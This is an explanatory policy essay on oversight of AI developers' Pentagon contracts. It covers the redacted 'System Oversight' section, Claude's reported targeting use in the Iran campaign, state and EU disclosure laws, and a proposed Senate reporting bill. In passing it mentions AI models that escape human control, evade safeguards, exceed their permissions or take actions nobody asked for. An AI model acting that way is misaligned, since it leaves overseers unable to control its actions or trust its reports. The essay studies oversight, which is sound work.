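Most of what the public knows about the 2025 agreements comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit that The Intercept pursued with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government produced more than 400 pages but withheld a great deal, including descriptions of the new products and services the Pentagon added to its orders as the project grew. It cited corporate confidentiality as well as military secrecy, so some of this information might have stayed hidden even in a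 civilian contract.

The most important gap for safety is in OpenAI's agreement of 27 February 2026 for classified work. The government blacked out its entire "System Oversight" section. OpenAI says its own filters and cleared staff monitor the military's use of its models. The hidden text might confirm this, or give the company much less access than its public statements suggest. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but as of September the government had not yet produced those companies' agreements for classified networks.

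Outsiders can't easily tell even which of the released documents are contracts. The Intercept (2026) reports that the records request covered only final, signed documents and that none of the released pages was marked as a draft. But the Pentagon and OpenAI both say the page that calls for "minimal refusal rates" is a draft.

The released pages have still let outsiders question the companies' public statements. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and war at the University of Cambridge, pointed out that the companies agreed to refine their models for uses including "autonomous systems". She thought this cast doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI say they place on autonomous weapons. But "autonomous systems" also covers unarmed drones and office software, so the phrase is too broad to prove a contradiction.

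Senator Elizabeth Warren has tried to get the same information through Congress. She wrote to Pete Hegseth on 23 March 2026, after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and argued that the military had a duty to put meaningful constraints on its AI. In a second letter on 6 July, she complained that she still had no details of the contracts and asked for the full text of all eight by 20 July.

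Answers to several of her questions would help settle disputes about safety incentives. She asked whether the Pentagon had offered other companies terms that it refused Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. She also asked how the Pentagon checks AI-generated targeting information and what tests it runs to compare the accuracy of different developers' models. In announcing the agreements, the Pentagon had measured success only by use, citing tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of AI agents on GenAI.mil.

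No answer to either letter has become public. The Pentagon may have replied privately, although Warren asked for unclassified answers as far as practicable.

The Pentagon now publishes less about the office that buys and manages its AI. In September President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's new website names only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, and an anonymous source said that the officer who took over Maven in the summer had already left the job. A reorganization may explain the missing names, but a developer needs to know whom to contact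 to report a dangerous fault in its model.

### What developers know about their models in war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab. Amnesty International reported that it killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organizations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk. Hegseth promised a thorough investigation, but by June the Pentagon had not publicly accepted responsibility.

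US Central Command, which ran the campaign, was using Claude at the time. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Claude worked inside the Maven Smart System, which proposes targets, ranks them and helps match weapons to them. This does not establish that Claude had any role in choosing the school.

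Dario Amodei told Bloomberg in June that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models either and had no access to the records, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). He said he thought the military had respected Anthropic's principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web objected that he could not know this without knowing how the military used Claude. Amodei may have been relying on the Pentagon's ordinary procedures, which require a person to approve a strike, but he had no way to check whether the military followed them.

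Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, or one every 86 seconds. Spending an hour checking each target would have required 125 officers, each working an eight-hour shift. That is feasible for a large headquarters, and planners may have approved many of the targets days earlier. But nobody outside the military can tell whether the reviews were careful. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, warned that human approval could become a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, similarly worried that commanders would make more decisions instead of better ones.

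A developer with limited access to information about how its model was used may have little reason to ask for more, because a company that does not know what its model did is harder to blame. There is no evidence that Anthropic avoided finding out. OpenAI should be able to learn more through its cloud filters and cleared staff, if secrecy rules let them pass on what they find.

### What the law requires developers to publish

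Frontier developers normally publish a safety report when they release a model. None appears to have published a separate one for a version tuned for the military, though Vincent reported in September that such versions were already entering service.

*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a report before or when they make a new or "substantially modified" model available to someone else. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must include a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk. The law makes no general exception for military customers, so it may require a report on models supplied to them.

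A developer can still publish little or nothing about a military version. It decides, in its own published framework, how large a change counts as substantial. It can also redact what it must to protect national security, as long as it keeps the full text for five years and explains the redactions as far as secrecy allows.

The law also "shall not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. The words "strictly" and "to the extent" make this narrower than an exemption for military suppliers. If a contract forbids a developer from publishing certain test results, the developer can withhold them but must still follow the rest of the law. A contract clause allowing any lawful use of a model would not remove the duty to publish a report, because a company can comply with both.

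The law is weak here because a federal contract alone can create the conflict. An agency and a developer could agree to keep a whole evaluation confidential even if no federal law made it secret, and the state's requirement would not apply. The same clause covers SB 53's whistleblower protections, which bar developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority. A secrecy term in a federal contract might remove that protection for reports to the state, though it would be less likely to conflict with reports to a federal authority.

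The definition of catastrophic risk excludes even more military uses. It covers only risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped human control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime. The law also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The strike on Minab killed enough people to meet the first condition. But if a person made the final decision, the strike would not count as something a model did without oversight, even if Claude had suggested the target.

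The amended version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no clause on federal contracts and makes general exceptions only for academic research and a state-backed computing consortium. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

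The missing clause may make little practical difference. New York excludes lawful federal activity in the same words as California and allows the same redactions for national security, and no state can order a company to publish federal secrets. But a developer that wants to withhold part of a report in New York will need one of the permitted reasons for redaction, and a confidentiality term in its contract will not be enough. Fines under both laws are small for a frontier developer, at up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeated violations in New York.

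The European Union's AI Act goes further than either state. Article 2 exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the operator is an army or a private company. Recital 24 justifies this partly on the grounds that member states are responsible for their own security and that international law covers armed conflict.

The exemption is broader in the article itself than in the European Commission's summary, which says it covers systems "exclusively designed" for these purposes. The article applies to a system "with or without modification", so an ordinary office chatbot could qualify if an army were its only user. A system sold for both civilian and military use is not exempt. According to Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, national security is hard to separate from public security, which includes much police work. A developer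 that sells the same system to an intelligence agency and a police force could therefore be unsure which rules apply.

The European exemption has a limited effect on the Pentagon's suppliers, because a model that only American forces use in the United States is not on the European market anyway. It will matter more if developers sell military versions to European governments.

All three laws also mainly address dangers other than the ones soldiers meet most often. A model that sometimes mistakes a school for a barracks has a serious reliability problem, but SB 53 would not require its developer to publish the error rate.

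### What classified work protects

There are good reasons to keep some of this information secret. An enemy could use a list of images that fool a targeting model to learn how to hide its tanks or make the model flag a hospital. Some tests also depend on secret information, as the tests of Anthropic's nuclear classifier did.

Classified work also makes developers improve their security. The government vets the people who handle the system and the buildings they work in, and the most sensitive models run on networks separate from the public internet. These precautions make it harder to steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. This also protects the public, because a thief could remove the model's safeguards and use it against anyone.

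But a foreign spy will go after the least protected copy. If the military version uses nearly the same weights as the commercial one, securing it heavily does little good while the commercial version is kept in ordinary data centers. Classified work reduces the public's risk from stolen weights only if the developer applies what it learns to its other copies, or hires security staff who work on both versions. The developer has its own reasons to do this, since its weights are among its most valuable assets.

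Security measures also do not stop a model from behaving badly when authorized people use it. A cleared engineer on an isolated network can still deploy a model that invents facts or exceeds its permissions, and the isolation means fewer people can notice.

### Who could check in the public's place

The Pentagon's inspector general can examine classified programs and publishes many of its reports, with sensitive passages removed. By law, the defense secretary can stop an audit that requires access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but the inspector general must then tell Congress. The inspector general also has little job security, and Trump dismissed the one serving in January 2025, along with more than a dozen inspectors general at other agencies.

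Congress has more power but has used little of it. Its committees can hold closed hearings, demand documents and withhold money. A single senator can only request information, and Warren's July letter suggests that such requests have not produced even the contracts. Congressional pressure has worked mostly after a visible disaster, such as the loss of the submarine Thresher.

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, that would make the reporting routine. Large AI contractors would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights, how they protect those weights, and whether their models have evaded safeguards or taken actions that nobody asked for. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate and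 complete. The table compares the bill's deadlines with those in the two state laws.

| Rule | Who receives reports of incidents | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's emergency services office | 15 days | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | The Pentagon | 72 hours for incidents such as stolen weights, 7 days for serious flaws or worrying behavior | Proposed |

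Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger, and direct the developer to a suitable authority such as the police.

This bill is the clearest attempt to use defense revenue to reward safety work. A developer that wanted Pentagon business would have to track and disclose its models' misbehavior, including alignment failures as well as errors. The bill would also help the Pentagon compare suppliers. A developer that hid a problem could lose the Pentagon as a customer, which is a modest penalty for a company that earns billions elsewhere.

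The bill would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, among other conditions. The 2025 agreements meet that threshold if the bill counts the contract ceiling of $200 million, but OpenAI's falls far short if it counts only money committed, which was $2 million as of March 2026.

The reports would also go to the Pentagon, which has its own reasons to keep problems quiet. It wants to keep using the models and may share the blame for a failure. Sending the reports to a second recipient, such as a congressional committee, would make it harder for the department and its supplier to hide a problem together.

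Cleared evaluators from outside the Pentagon could do some of the technical work. The Commerce Department's testers, for example, can test what a model can do. To learn how officers use it or how often they overrule it, the testers would need military records that only the Pentagon can provide. Outside experts also need security clearances, which the government can revoke.

Even good inspectors cannot do everything that publicity does. Customers and employees can react to a failure only if they hear about it. RSA sold a flawed product for years to buyers who did not know about the payment behind it. An inspector who finds a similar problem in a military model can tell the Pentagon to fix it, but needs officials' permission to warn a hospital that uses the same model.

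The Pentagon could release some information without helping an enemy. It could publish how many serious AI incidents it investigated each year, how many were caused by the model rather than its users, and whether the developer had fixed the problem. Starting in January 2027, California must publish anonymized yearly summaries of incident reports, and New York must start a year later. Both states will leave out anything that would endanger national security.
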